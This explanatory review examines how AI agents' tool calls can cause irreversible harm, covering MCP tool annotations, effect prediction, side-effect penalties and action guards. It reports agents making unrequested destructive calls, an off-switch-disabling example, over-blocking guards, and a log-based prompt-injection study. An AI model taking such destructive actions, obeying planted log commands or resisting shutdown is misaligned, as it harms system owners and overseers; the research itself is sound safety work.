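All four annotation names end in "Hint" because nothing guarantees that a server's annotations are accurate. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* says that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it knows it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by letting each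 host decide how much to trust each server. According to the maintainers, most hosts trust any server that a user has installed.

Even honest annotations can mislead an owner worried about permanent harm, because the Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts "destructive" updates with "only additive" ones. Emails and charges only add something, so a server could reasonably label both as non-destructive, although neither can be taken back. Changing the checkout program's memory limit counts as destructive because it overwrites the old value, although the agent can easily restore it. A host that warned users only about destructive tools might therefore warn them about the memory limit but not about the email to ten thousand customers.

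### How many tools carry labels

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the annotations in use. They copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and contacted all 9,234 servers that offered a remote connection. Of these, 4,838 returned a list of tools, for a total of 98,291 tools. One publisher provided 45% of the tools and had set all four annotations on each of them.

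| Annotations | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| None | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| States whether its changes are destructive, and isn't labelled read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Says it is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 74.0% is therefore weak evidence of what most publishers do. A label also doesn't show that anyone thought about the tool. In the whole census, 39.9% of tools carried the same combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world), but only 7.3% did when the largest publisher was excluded, so that publisher had evidently applied a template. A template may be right for thousands of similar lookup tools, but Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census can't show whether this one is.

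The true share of destructive tools is higher than 3.1%. The 26.0% with no annotations count as destructive by default, and some of them surely are. Of the tools they judged, Waghmare and Sufi marked 21% as irreversible. Their sample and definition were different, so the gap between 3.1% and 21% doesn't measure how many destructive tools go unlabelled, but it is large enough to suggest that many do.

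The census covered only servers that people reach over a network. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 candidates and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in an earlier, hand-picked sample of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common labelling is.

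In Afsar's sample, every server with tools either annotated all of them (72 servers) or none (122). This suggests that developers mostly decide once whether to label a server's tools, perhaps influenced by the examples and libraries they start from, which can be poor guides. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) reports that 17 of the 18 tools in MCP's own example server had no annotations until that change added them in May 2026. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a library of scientific tools, reverses MCP's defaults by marking a tool as read-only and non-destructive unless its developer decides otherwise. That suits a library mostly of database lookups, but if a developer forgets to change the setting for a tool that writes data, hosts will receive a false label instead of a missing one.

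### Two ways for a label to be wrong

For any single call, a false read-only label is far worse than a missing label. If a tool that changes the orders table is labelled read-only, a host that relies on the label runs it without prompting the user. A missing label on a tool that only reads the logs means that a cautious host prompts the user for approval, which takes a few seconds.

But missing labels are much more common, and their harm adds up. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 calls a week, of which 990 only read. If half of those reads go through unlabelled tools, the administrator gets 495 needless approval requests along with the 10 for calls that change something. Participants in Anthropic's study refused dangerous commands less often late in a session, so someone facing 505 requests a week may well approve one that would drop a table.

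HTTP has had both problems too. Some harmless requests, such as a search with a very long form, have to use POST, which browsers must assume is unsafe. When a user reloaded such a page, the browser asked for a confirmation that was confusing and unnecessary. IETF's *The Safe Response Header Field* proposed letting servers mark those responses as safe so that browsers could skip the confirmation. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, propose a new method for the same purpose, which can carry a long query like POST but counts as safe like GET. Both proposals reduce needless warnings, but they also add a label that server owners can apply incorrectly.

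Better labelling makes the remaining false labels more dangerous. If the administrator gets only 10 questions a week, they will probably read each one, so the tool most likely to do damage is one falsely labelled read-only, which runs without a question. False labels are also dangerous in modes that offer an agent only read-only tools, such as the one that about 17% of GitHub's MCP server users turn on. If such a mode chooses tools by their labels, one false label gives the agent a way to make changes in sessions where the user wanted to prevent them.

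Honest mistakes also seem more likely to understate a tool's risk than to overstate it. The corrections to Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels nearly always made them more severe. People notice a tool's purpose more easily than its other effects. A server's publisher has a further reason to understate the risk, since a read-only label spares its users interruptions, and a malicious publisher can lie.

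For these reasons, an owner should let a label make the agent more careful, but not less careful unless other evidence supports the label. A host can safely act on an untrusted server's label that a tool is destructive, because the worst result is an unnecessary question, but it should not rely on that server's read-only labels.

### Enforcement and audit

The MCP maintainers similarly distinguish hints, which remain useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, whose value depends on their being true. They recommend enforcing contracts with other mechanisms, such as permissions, network controls or a sandbox.

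The shop can do this for the servers it runs itself by giving each tool labelled read-only a database account that can only read. If a label is wrong, the tool's write fails with an error, and somebody corrects the label before it does harm. The shop can't do the same for a server run by another company, because that company holds the credentials and the shop can't see what they permit. The AWS and Kubernetes cases also show that someone has to check what each "read" permission includes.

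An audit could show how far to trust labels that nobody enforces. The auditor would run tools labelled read-only against test accounts, compare the state before and after each call, and count the tools that changed something. If 300 tools chosen at random all left the state unchanged, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such labels are false, at least for the calls tried. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tools. The sample would have to be spread across publishers because, by the census figures, one publisher accounts for about 73% of the tools that carry both a read-only label and a value for destructiveHint. A simple random sample would mostly measure that publisher's template.

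Reading the code can also help. SonarSource, which makes software for checking code, has a rule that flags for review web addresses where a safe HTTP method can change the application's state. Such a review could have found Backpack's delete links before Google did, but users of a remote server seldom have access to its code.

A recent change to MCP makes outside audits somewhat easier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of tools a server returns no longer varies between connections under the revision of 28 July. An auditor and an agent should therefore see the same labels on a server that follows the protocol. The server's owner can still replace the code behind a tool after the audit, so the result would need a date and a version, and somebody would have to repeat the test after each update.

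Neither enforcement nor audit can fix a label that is too coarse. A tool called `run_query` may read the last hour's orders in one call and drop the orders table in the next. Any single label for it will be wrong for some calls, and labeling it as not read-only makes the host ask for approval of every harmless query. The group now working on MCP annotations lists whether annotations should be able to change between calls as an open question in its charter (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It is also discussing a proposal for checks before a call runs. Either change would require the server to work out what a particular call will do.

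## Whether an action's effects can be worked out before it runs

The most direct way to find out what a call will do is to read it before running it. A program can recognize almost instantly that a request to count the rows in an orders table is harmless. But agents also write scripts with conditions, loops and calls to other programs, and no checker can be right about all such scripts.

### Reading the code

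No checker can correctly determine, for every script, whether running it will drop the orders table. For any program P that doesn't touch the table, someone could write a script that runs P and then drops the table. The script drops the table only if P finishes, so a correct checker would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs.

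The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A conservative checker is still possible because it doesn't have to decide every case. It approves a script as read-only if it can prove that no path through the script leads to a write, and it flags every other script as a possible write. It should therefore never approve a script that writes, but it will flag many that don't. For example, if a script deletes old logs only when the disk is more than 95% full, the checker flags it even when the disk is 40% full, because one possible path leads to the deletion.

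Effect systems build this kind of check into a programming language. Each function has to list the effects it may have, such as writing to a file. If it calls another function whose effects are missing from its own list, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. An effect system can therefore enforce Meyer's rule that queries should change nothing, which was only a convention. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) mention a recent version for agents by Odersky and colleagues, in which agents write code and the language tracks what that code can do.

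The guarantee is weakest where the program interacts with external systems. A function that can send any text to a database has to list "may write" even if a particular query only reads, so this has the same problem as a single label on `run_query`.

Shell commands are harder still, because their effects depend on the values filled in and on the state of the machine at that moment.

| Command | Harmless if | Ruinous if |
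|---|---|---|
| Copy `new.conf` to `checkout.conf` | No file called `checkout.conf` exists | That file holds the only copy of the live settings |
| Go to the `logs` folder, then delete every file in the current folder | `logs` exists and holds only old logs | `logs` is missing, and the shell deletes the files in the folder it was already in |
| `rm -r "$DIR"/*`, which deletes everything in the folder that `DIR` names | `DIR` names a temporary folder | `DIR` is empty, so the deletion starts at the top of the file system |
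| Run the commands in `fix.sql` | The file contains only queries | Somebody has added a deletion to the file |

The text of each command is the same in both cases, so a checker has to look up the current values as well as read the command. Those values can change between the check and the run.

### Running it on a copy

When the text doesn't show whether an operation changes state, an owner can run the operation on a copy of the system and compare the state before and after. Kovalenko and Redchych did this for 128 functions in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well models use tools. The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. Their documentation describes their inputs and outputs, but not what they change.

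The researchers called each function from many different starting states, aiming for 20 successful calls, and replayed more than 5,000 recorded conversations. They counted a function as a write if any successful call changed the state, and they repeated each write to see whether it was idempotent. They found 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent.

These results depend on what counts as state. The comparison excluded clocks and random-number generators, which would otherwise make nearly every action look like a write. It also excluded a price quote that the travel service saves when an agent asks what a flight costs and uses up when the agent books. If the quote had been included, asking for a price would have counted as a write. The `cd` command, which moves to another folder, changes only a hidden record of the current folder. The paper's text lists `cd` among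 the writes, but its totals add up only if `cd` is one of the 79 reads.

A comparison also misses anything the copy leaves out. Contacting customer support changes nothing in the simulator, although at a real company somebody would have to answer. Placing an order in the simulator doesn't reduce the trading account's balance.

A small number of trials can also miss rare changes. If a function changes the state in a fraction *p* of calls, the chance of seeing no change in 20 independent calls is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

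*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A function that did not change the system's state in any of 20 trials could still change it in about 14% of calls. This figure assumes that the trials resemble the calls the agent will make later. For example, if a function archives old orders only on the first day of each month, trials run on any other day would not reveal the change.

If the shop needs to check only one risky command, it can avoid this problem by having the agent run that command, with its real arguments, on a fresh fork of the live system. Nobody then has to generalize from other calls. The usual limits of a fork still apply, such as missing outside services.

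### Deciding which changes are destructive

A comparison can show that a row has disappeared, but not whether the loss matters. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore labelled which of the 49 writes were destructive, and had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, do the same. Destructive writes here include overwriting data and acting in the physical world. None of the four annotators saw the others' labels.

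All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly high, but the 11 writes without full agreement include some very ordinary actions.

| Action | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Overwrite a file's contents | Both models called it destructive, and both people did not |
| Remove an empty folder | Both people called it destructive, and both models did not |
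| File a support ticket | Both models called it destructive, and both people did not |
| Cancel an order in the trading account | One model disagreed with the other three annotators |
| Contact customer support | One person disagreed with the other three annotators |
| Move a file, unfollow a user, take a stock off a watchlist, press a brake pedal, release it, or apply the parking brake | One person alone called each of these destructive |

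More trials in the simulator would not resolve these disagreements, because the annotators already knew what each action was described as doing and disagreed about whether it mattered. An agent can quickly recreate an empty folder, and by Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions its removal would be restorable if the agent had recorded the folder's details and nobody had tried to use it in the meantime. Kovalenko and Redchych nevertheless classify the removal as unrestorable.

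They settled every dispute by counting a write as destructive if any annotator had marked it that way. This gave 24 destructive writes, while the individual annotators had marked 16, 16, 17 and 21. As a result, moving a file now counts as destructive, although they cite that same label as an error in their earlier work.

The choice of boundary greatly affects how careless a model looks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, made 70 unrequested destructive calls under the first author's labels and 201 under the final labels. But the ranking of the twelve models that the authors rescored stayed almost the same, so an owner can use such labels to compare two agents, but should ask for the definition before relying on a count of "destructive actions".

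### What models do with the labels

The original benchmark checks only the state at the end of a conversation, so a model can delete a file and recreate it without losing points. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the conversations and failed any in which the model made an unrequested destructive call or repeated a write that wasn't idempotent. On the basic tasks, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5% and lost first place to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which fell from 71.5% to 69.0%.

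Many of the unrequested calls came in tests that withheld a function the task needed. Some models used a destructive function in its place instead of stopping, and one small model did so 129 times in 200 conversations. The shop's agent could do the same when its owners remove a tool to make it safer, so they should check what the remaining tools can do.

The researchers also added the effect labels to the functions' descriptions, using three of the four MCP annotations, to see whether models would act more carefully. None of the eight models changed measurably. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three and rose for five, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.9 percentage points. The researchers never told the models to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might still help. Without one, an accurate label seems to protect the system only if the host acts on it.

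In another version of the test, a scripted user answered when a model asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required at least one destructive call, no model completed more than 6 correctly with every destructive call confirmed. Claude Haiku 5.5, which did best, got a "yes" from the user before only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls. It solved more tasks when the user could answer, mainly because it asked what the user meant rather than whether it could proceed.

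These figures measure what models do by default, not whether they would disobey a rule, because the user had usually requested the action already, and nobody had told the models to ask again. But an owner who wants confirmation before each destructive call can't assume the model will ask for it.

### Learning from the order of events

Labelling actions by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for signs of irreversibility in records of past events. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn and colleagues, starts from the idea that if two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. For example, a vase is always whole before it is broken, but a door can be open both before and after it is closed.

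For two states *s* and *s′*, the method estimates how often *s′* comes later:

ψ(*s′*, *s*) = E[pairs of visits with *s′* after *s*] / E[all pairs of visits to *s* and *s′*]

Both averages are over runs of the agent. The method scores an action by averaging ψ(*s′*, *s*) over the states *s′* that the action may lead to. A score near 1 suggests that the action is irreversible, and a score near 0.5 suggests that it can be reversed.

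If the shop's memory limit goes from 4 GB to 2 GB and back to 4 GB, the 2 GB state comes after one 4 GB state and before the other, so its score is 0.5. If the record shows a table present twice and then missing twice, "missing" comes later in all four present-missing pairs, so the score is 1. In practice, a neural network learns to order pairs of observations, which requires no human labels.

However, the score is based on what the agent has done rather than what it could do. Sorstkins and colleagues point out that if an agent nearly always behaves the same way and never goes back, the method may mark reversible actions as irreversible. It also considers only events within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. The shop's order numbers only go up, so a network could tell which of any two records came first by comparing those numbers, and every action would then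 look irreversible.

The method can also fail in the opposite direction. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) considers an object that has fallen out of a robot's reach. Once the object lies still, each moment looks exactly like the next, so the order of events can't distinguish a permanently stuck object from one merely at rest.

Shaik and Venkataraman instead use a simulator to look for a way back. Their program saves the exact state, tries many ways of returning to a normal starting position, and then restores the saved state. If every attempt fails, it marks the state as irreversible. The search tests what the robot can do next and doesn't depend on what the robot happened to do before, though a failed search doesn't prove that no way back exists. The shop could run the same kind of search on a fork, for example by testing whether a backup restores a deleted table.

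Sorstkins and colleagues replaced the ordering network with a direct count of returns. After the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the program waits *K* steps and records *y* = 1 if the agent has come back to *s*, or *y* = 0 if it hasn't. It then updates its estimate Φ of the chance of returning:

Φ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)Φ(*s*, *a*) + α*y*

With α at 0.1, one failure to return lowers an estimate of 0.50 to 0.45. The estimate adapts as the agent learns, but the agent needs repeated failures to recognize an irreversible action. Repeated failures are acceptable in a simulated grid, but not in the shop, which has only one orders table. In the cliff test, using this estimate as a penalty did not make the agent any safer.

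Knowing that an action is irreversible doesn't always help an agent avoid it. Shaik and Venkataraman tested several learning methods, including *Leave no Trace* and *Learning to Undo*, and found that agents nobody reset got stuck more often as traps became harder to escape. In a simulated robot-arm task, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the safe margin at the table's edge shrank. When the researchers added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach, the share dropped to zero, so making the mistake recoverable worked better than training the agent to avoid it.

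### Penalizing lost options

An agent can also estimate how much an action would limit what anyone can do later, and lose reward for it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the ordinary reward *r*:

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β *d*(new state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state that the new state is compared with, *d* measures how far the two differ, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. The penalty can discourage an agent from breaking a vase on its way across a room, while still allowing it to break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

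Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the ability to reach other states:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all |*S*| possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it certainly can.

Suppose a database has three tables, each either present or permanently gone. There are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every table exists. If it drops one table, it can no longer reach the four states that include that table, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it drops two, it loses access to six states and the penalty rises to 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. After dropping one table, an agent using that measure would have no reason to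 avoid dropping the others.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. The method, called attainable utility preservation, compares an action *a* with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)|

*Q_i* is the most reward the agent could expect to earn from then on if it pursued goal *i*. The agent's reward falls by λ times the penalty, divided by the sum of the *Q_i*(*s*, ∅). If two goals are worth 10 and 5 when the agent does nothing, and an action lowers the first to 4, the penalty is 6 and the agent's reward falls by 6λ/15, or 0.4λ.

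The goals can be random. In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough for an agent to avoid damage that nobody had described to it, because damage tends to make many goals harder to achieve at once. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then used a single random goal in much larger simulated worlds (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). The agent completed its task and avoided "many side effects", though perhaps not all.

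The choice of baseline can make these penalties backfire. Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues describe these cases:

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent stops other people from changing things | It takes a dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent cancels the benefit of its own work | It rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back |
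| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed harm unless the agent simulates what follows | It puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later |

An agent using the first baseline might block the shop's new orders, since each one permanently changes the orders table. An agent using the second might repair the checkout and then break it again.

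The error from delayed effects can be large. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can disable its off switch at either of its first two steps. Staying on earns 1 per step, which is worth 250 with a discount factor of 0.996. Doing nothing now looks worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is the difference, 1, when it should be about 250. An agent that simulates several steps ahead can correct this, but it needs a good model of the system.

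Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that relative reachability can't be computed exactly for anything much larger than a small grid, because it compares every pair of states. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is not always a safe standard, since a driverless car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. When the shop's checkout is failing, doing nothing leaves customers unable to pay.

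Lindner and colleagues also argue that somebody still has to specify what is valuable when using these measures. In the example with three tables, the penalty is 0.5 for dropping either a table of temporary data or the orders table. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback. But choosing those weights requires deciding which changes matter, and the penalty was supposed to avoid that decision.

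Research on language models has begun to use penalties of this kind. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents that received requests for favours, some of which would harm a team that wasn't there to object. For these harmful favours, penalizing the harm reduced how often it occurred from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the share of all favours agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

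### Predicting effects from rules or with a model

An agent's host could instead predict the effects of each call as the agent proposes it, which language models can do to some extent. Kovalenko and Redchych describe ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the real tools so that researchers can see risky behaviour without any consequences. Such a model can predict how tools usually behave, but it has no information about how this particular shop is set up.

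Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, rely on written rules. For each tool that changes something, a person records how to reverse it and gives a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. POLAR combines these rules with the current records to look for a way back, and scores each step as follows:

| How the action can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
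| Another tool offsets it at some loss, such as a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It reaches somebody outside the system | 0 |

A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If *w* is 0.9, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.81 and the action goes ahead, while a loss of 0.2 gives 0.72 and POLAR blocks it. Adding an email to either sequence lowers its score to zero.

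Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But gpt-oss-120B, one of the strongest models, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. Using a language model instead of POLAR to review each change worked about equally well overall, raising scores in 9 of the 18 combinations.

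POLAR blocked 1,745 calls. For 52% of them, it found no way to reverse the action, and nearly all the others would have reached somebody outside the system. Nobody checked which of the blocked calls were harmful, so POLAR's false alarm rate and the amount of harm it prevented are unknown. On the airline tasks, a version with nearly all the rules for reversing actions switched off blocked almost every change and improved one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The improvement may therefore have come simply from making fewer changes.

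POLAR probably stopped many calls that the company would have allowed. It blocked about two calls for every three conversations. On the same benchmark, without any guard, a language-model judge found a call that broke the company's policy in 9.7% of conversations. That figure comes from *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard that checks each call against formal rules, for instance refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed. The comparison is rough because the two studies didn't use the same set of models and an agent can propose a blocked call repeatedly.

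*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) does report false alarms, for a narrower task. Something may change between the time an agent reads a record and the time it acts on it, so a guard checks whether the action is still right. The study tested three guards on 1,600 cases in which the change made no difference to the action.

| Guard | Harmless cases wrongly blocked | Share of all decisions completed safely |
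|---|---|---|
| Global counter of changes | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version number of the record | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions the action depends on | 0% | 74.4% |

If the shop's agent is about to refund an order, the last kind of guard would check that the customer has paid and hasn't already received a refund. If someone had just corrected the delivery address, this guard would still allow the refund, whereas a guard based on the record's version number would block it. In a replay of the tests, none of the three kinds of guard let an unsafe write through. However, somebody has to write down every condition that matters, and the guard has to check them at the moment of the write. In a separate test where someone withdrew the agent's permission between the check and the action, 9.1% of writes were unsafe.

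A gate can also require evidence before a destructive action without predicting the action's effects. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work while trying to fix it. The study then added a gate that blocked destructive calls until the agent cited new evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. This reduced the rate of needless corrections from 41.9% to 11.9%, though agents still admitted to mistakes they hadn't made in more than a fifth of cases. The gate still needs a list of destructive calls.

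### What would settle the dispute

Researchers who disagree about whether an action's effects can be predicted are often answering different questions. One is whether the action changes the system's state, which can be tested on a copy, at least for the state the copy contains. The other is whether the change matters, which depends on what people want from the system. Four annotators given the same descriptions couldn't agree on this for 11 of 49 actions.

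To answer the factual question, researchers could collect actions that agents propose on systems like the shop's, have each method predict the changes, then run every action on a fresh fork and compare. They should report missed changes and false alarms separately, and include a guard that blocks everything as a baseline, since POLAR's results were hard to distinguish from that. Showing that a method misses fewer than 1% of changes would take about 300 cases without a miss, as with an audit of labels, but here each case must be an action that changes something. Showing this separately for unfamiliar tools, where labels and trained habits have been least reliable, would take a larger set.

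To test predictions about which changes matter, the people who run each system would have to label the changes without seeing the predictions. Their disagreements would limit how accurate any method could be. If two administrators of the same shop disagree about 10% of actions, no method can agree with both on more than 90%. The owners could reduce that disagreement by writing down which data they need and who depends on it, and the agent could also check this record before it acts.

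## What looking can disturb, and what it cannot reveal

Looking first makes sense only if looking does no harm and lets the agent predict what its actions will do. Both assumptions usually hold when the agent quickly checks one record. They are less reliable when it reads a lot of data or tries to predict the effect of an untested repair.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, a program installed only for monitoring caused ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services to fail or work badly for more than four hours. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers wanted a clearer view of these clusters, so they installed a new service to collect measurements from each cluster's control plane, the servers that manage the rest of the cluster.

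The new service made every server in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and the work per request grew with the size of the cluster. If that work grew in proportion to cluster size, the total load grew with the square of the number of servers, so a cluster 100 times as large as a test cluster would have had 10,000 times the load. In the largest clusters, thousands of servers sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

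Programs that were already running needed the control plane only for DNS, the directory they used to find each other's addresses. Each server kept copies of recent addresses, which hid the problem at first. As the copies expired over the next 20 minutes, programs lost contact with each other. By then, the rollout had reached more clusters.

OpenAI had tested the service on a staging cluster the day before, but the problem appeared only in clusters above a certain size. Engineers had checked how much memory and processor time the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane. They received the first alerts at 3:13 p.m. and knew the cause by 3:16. But they couldn't remove the service, because removing it required the overloaded control plane. They shrank clusters, blocked some requests and added control servers until they could reach the control plane again. The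 last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m.

An agent with a read-only credential couldn't have caused this exact accident, because installing the service was a change. But the requests did the damage, and a read-only agent can also send requests that put a heavy load on a system. It is likely to send the most when the system is already having problems.

### Heavy queries and locks

Suppose the shop's agent searches for every order whose delivery note mentions a late parcel. If no index covers the notes, the database has to read all million orders, which leaves less memory and disk access for customers' requests. If the agent gets no answer, it may also send the query again while the first one is still running.

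Reading can also delay other people, because databases use locks, which reserve data for one user while another waits. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary query doesn't stop customers from placing orders, but it does stop anyone from changing the table's structure until the query's transaction ends. If an engineer tries to add a column during the agent's long query, that command has to wait, and new orders wait behind it. The shop stops selling, although neither the query nor the new column alone would have caused this.

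A program can also deliberately lock a row when reading it, so that nothing else changes the row before the program acts. In the main tests in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, this prevented unsafe writes, but other programs had to wait to change the row. If a language model held such a lock on a customer's order while thinking for 30 seconds, the customer could wait up to 30 seconds to correct the order. PostgreSQL does not allow these locking reads in a read-only transaction.

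The owners can set a time limit for queries and have the agent read from a replica, a copy of the database that continuously receives changes from the main one. Heavy queries then don't slow the main database. However, the replica may be slightly behind, so the agent may see an order as unpaid just after the customer has paid.

### What reading exposes

Reading can give an agent information that it shouldn't have, such as the token that PocketOS's agent found in a file. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that keep online services running, therefore halves an agent's score for trying to read protected secrets, the same penalty as for trying to delete the whole application. None of the tested agents attempted either.

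Personal data creates a similar problem. If the agent fetches the last hour's orders, customers' names and addresses enter its context. If another company runs the model, the data also goes to that company, and no rollback can undo that. The shop can avoid most of this by giving the agent a version of the orders table without names and addresses, which is enough to investigate most slow checkouts.

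Logs can also contain text from outsiders that misleads the agent, so *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) treats them as untrusted. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging agents. When their instructions allowed them to fix problems, the models tried to run the planted command in 0% to 86% of trials, depending on the model. When told only to investigate and report, seven of the eight tried in less than 2% of trials, but the other still tried in 30%.

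That model also tried to run dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs. Some of those logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, so even an accurate record of a past repair can prompt an agent to repeat it. Shah recommends limiting debugging agents to reading, which stops them from carrying out such commands, but an agent can still pass a false diagnosis to an engineer who trusts it.

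### The gap between looking and acting

An observation can also become out of date before the agent uses it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines the problem for language-model agents as a gap between checking a state in one step and relying on it in a later one. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes the gap in web-browsing agents to the time the model needs to interpret a page and choose an action, which can be several seconds or longer.

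Suppose people change a certain record at random times, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that it changes while an agent thinks for 30 seconds is about 5%. The chance that it changes during a 15-minute wait for an administrator's approval is about 78%. Waiting for approval therefore makes an earlier observation much less reliable, so the agent should look again afterwards.

Checking a record again just before writing shortens the gap between looking and acting but doesn't close it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested this on a PostgreSQL database by forcing another program to write during the gap, and 45.5% of writes were unsafe whether or not a program had checked the record just beforehand. The database can close the gap by checking the conditions for the action and writing in a single step.

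*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* found that when a write depends on the record's version number being unchanged, the host should supply that number from its own log of the read. When models supplied it, they sometimes wrote a different number that happened to match the changed record, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the host supplied it.

### When reading closes off an option

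In classical decision theory, free information can't hurt someone deciding alone, because they can always ignore it. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether language models notice when this stops being true. In the test's 60 short stories, the agent may read some records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, reading only informs the agent, but under the other, whatever the agent has read must remain true after it travels back.

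In one story, a troupe needs a dragon head for a parade, but there is a 70% chance that it was left in the hall. The agent can go back and load the head onto the van, and must also send the troupe to the right gate. A notice gives the gate, and a photo shows whether the head is still in the hall. The agent should read the notice and ignore the photo, because it can make sure the head is on the van wherever it was left. If the agent looks at the photo and sees the head in the hall, the second rule prevents it from loading the head. Looking at the photo therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

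Zhang gave five models 30 stories with a harmful record like the photo, and ran each story 12 times under the second rule.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded | Read it when notes explained what each record would lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 81% |
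| Best possible policy | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule, because once they had read something that blocked a change, they usually gave up on that change or said it would fail. But they didn't apply the rule before reading. A general reminder in the rule, saying that reading could make some changes impossible, reduced their harmful reads by a third to a half. Repeating the reminder under every record reduced harmful reads to between 1% and 6%, and the models still read the records they needed.

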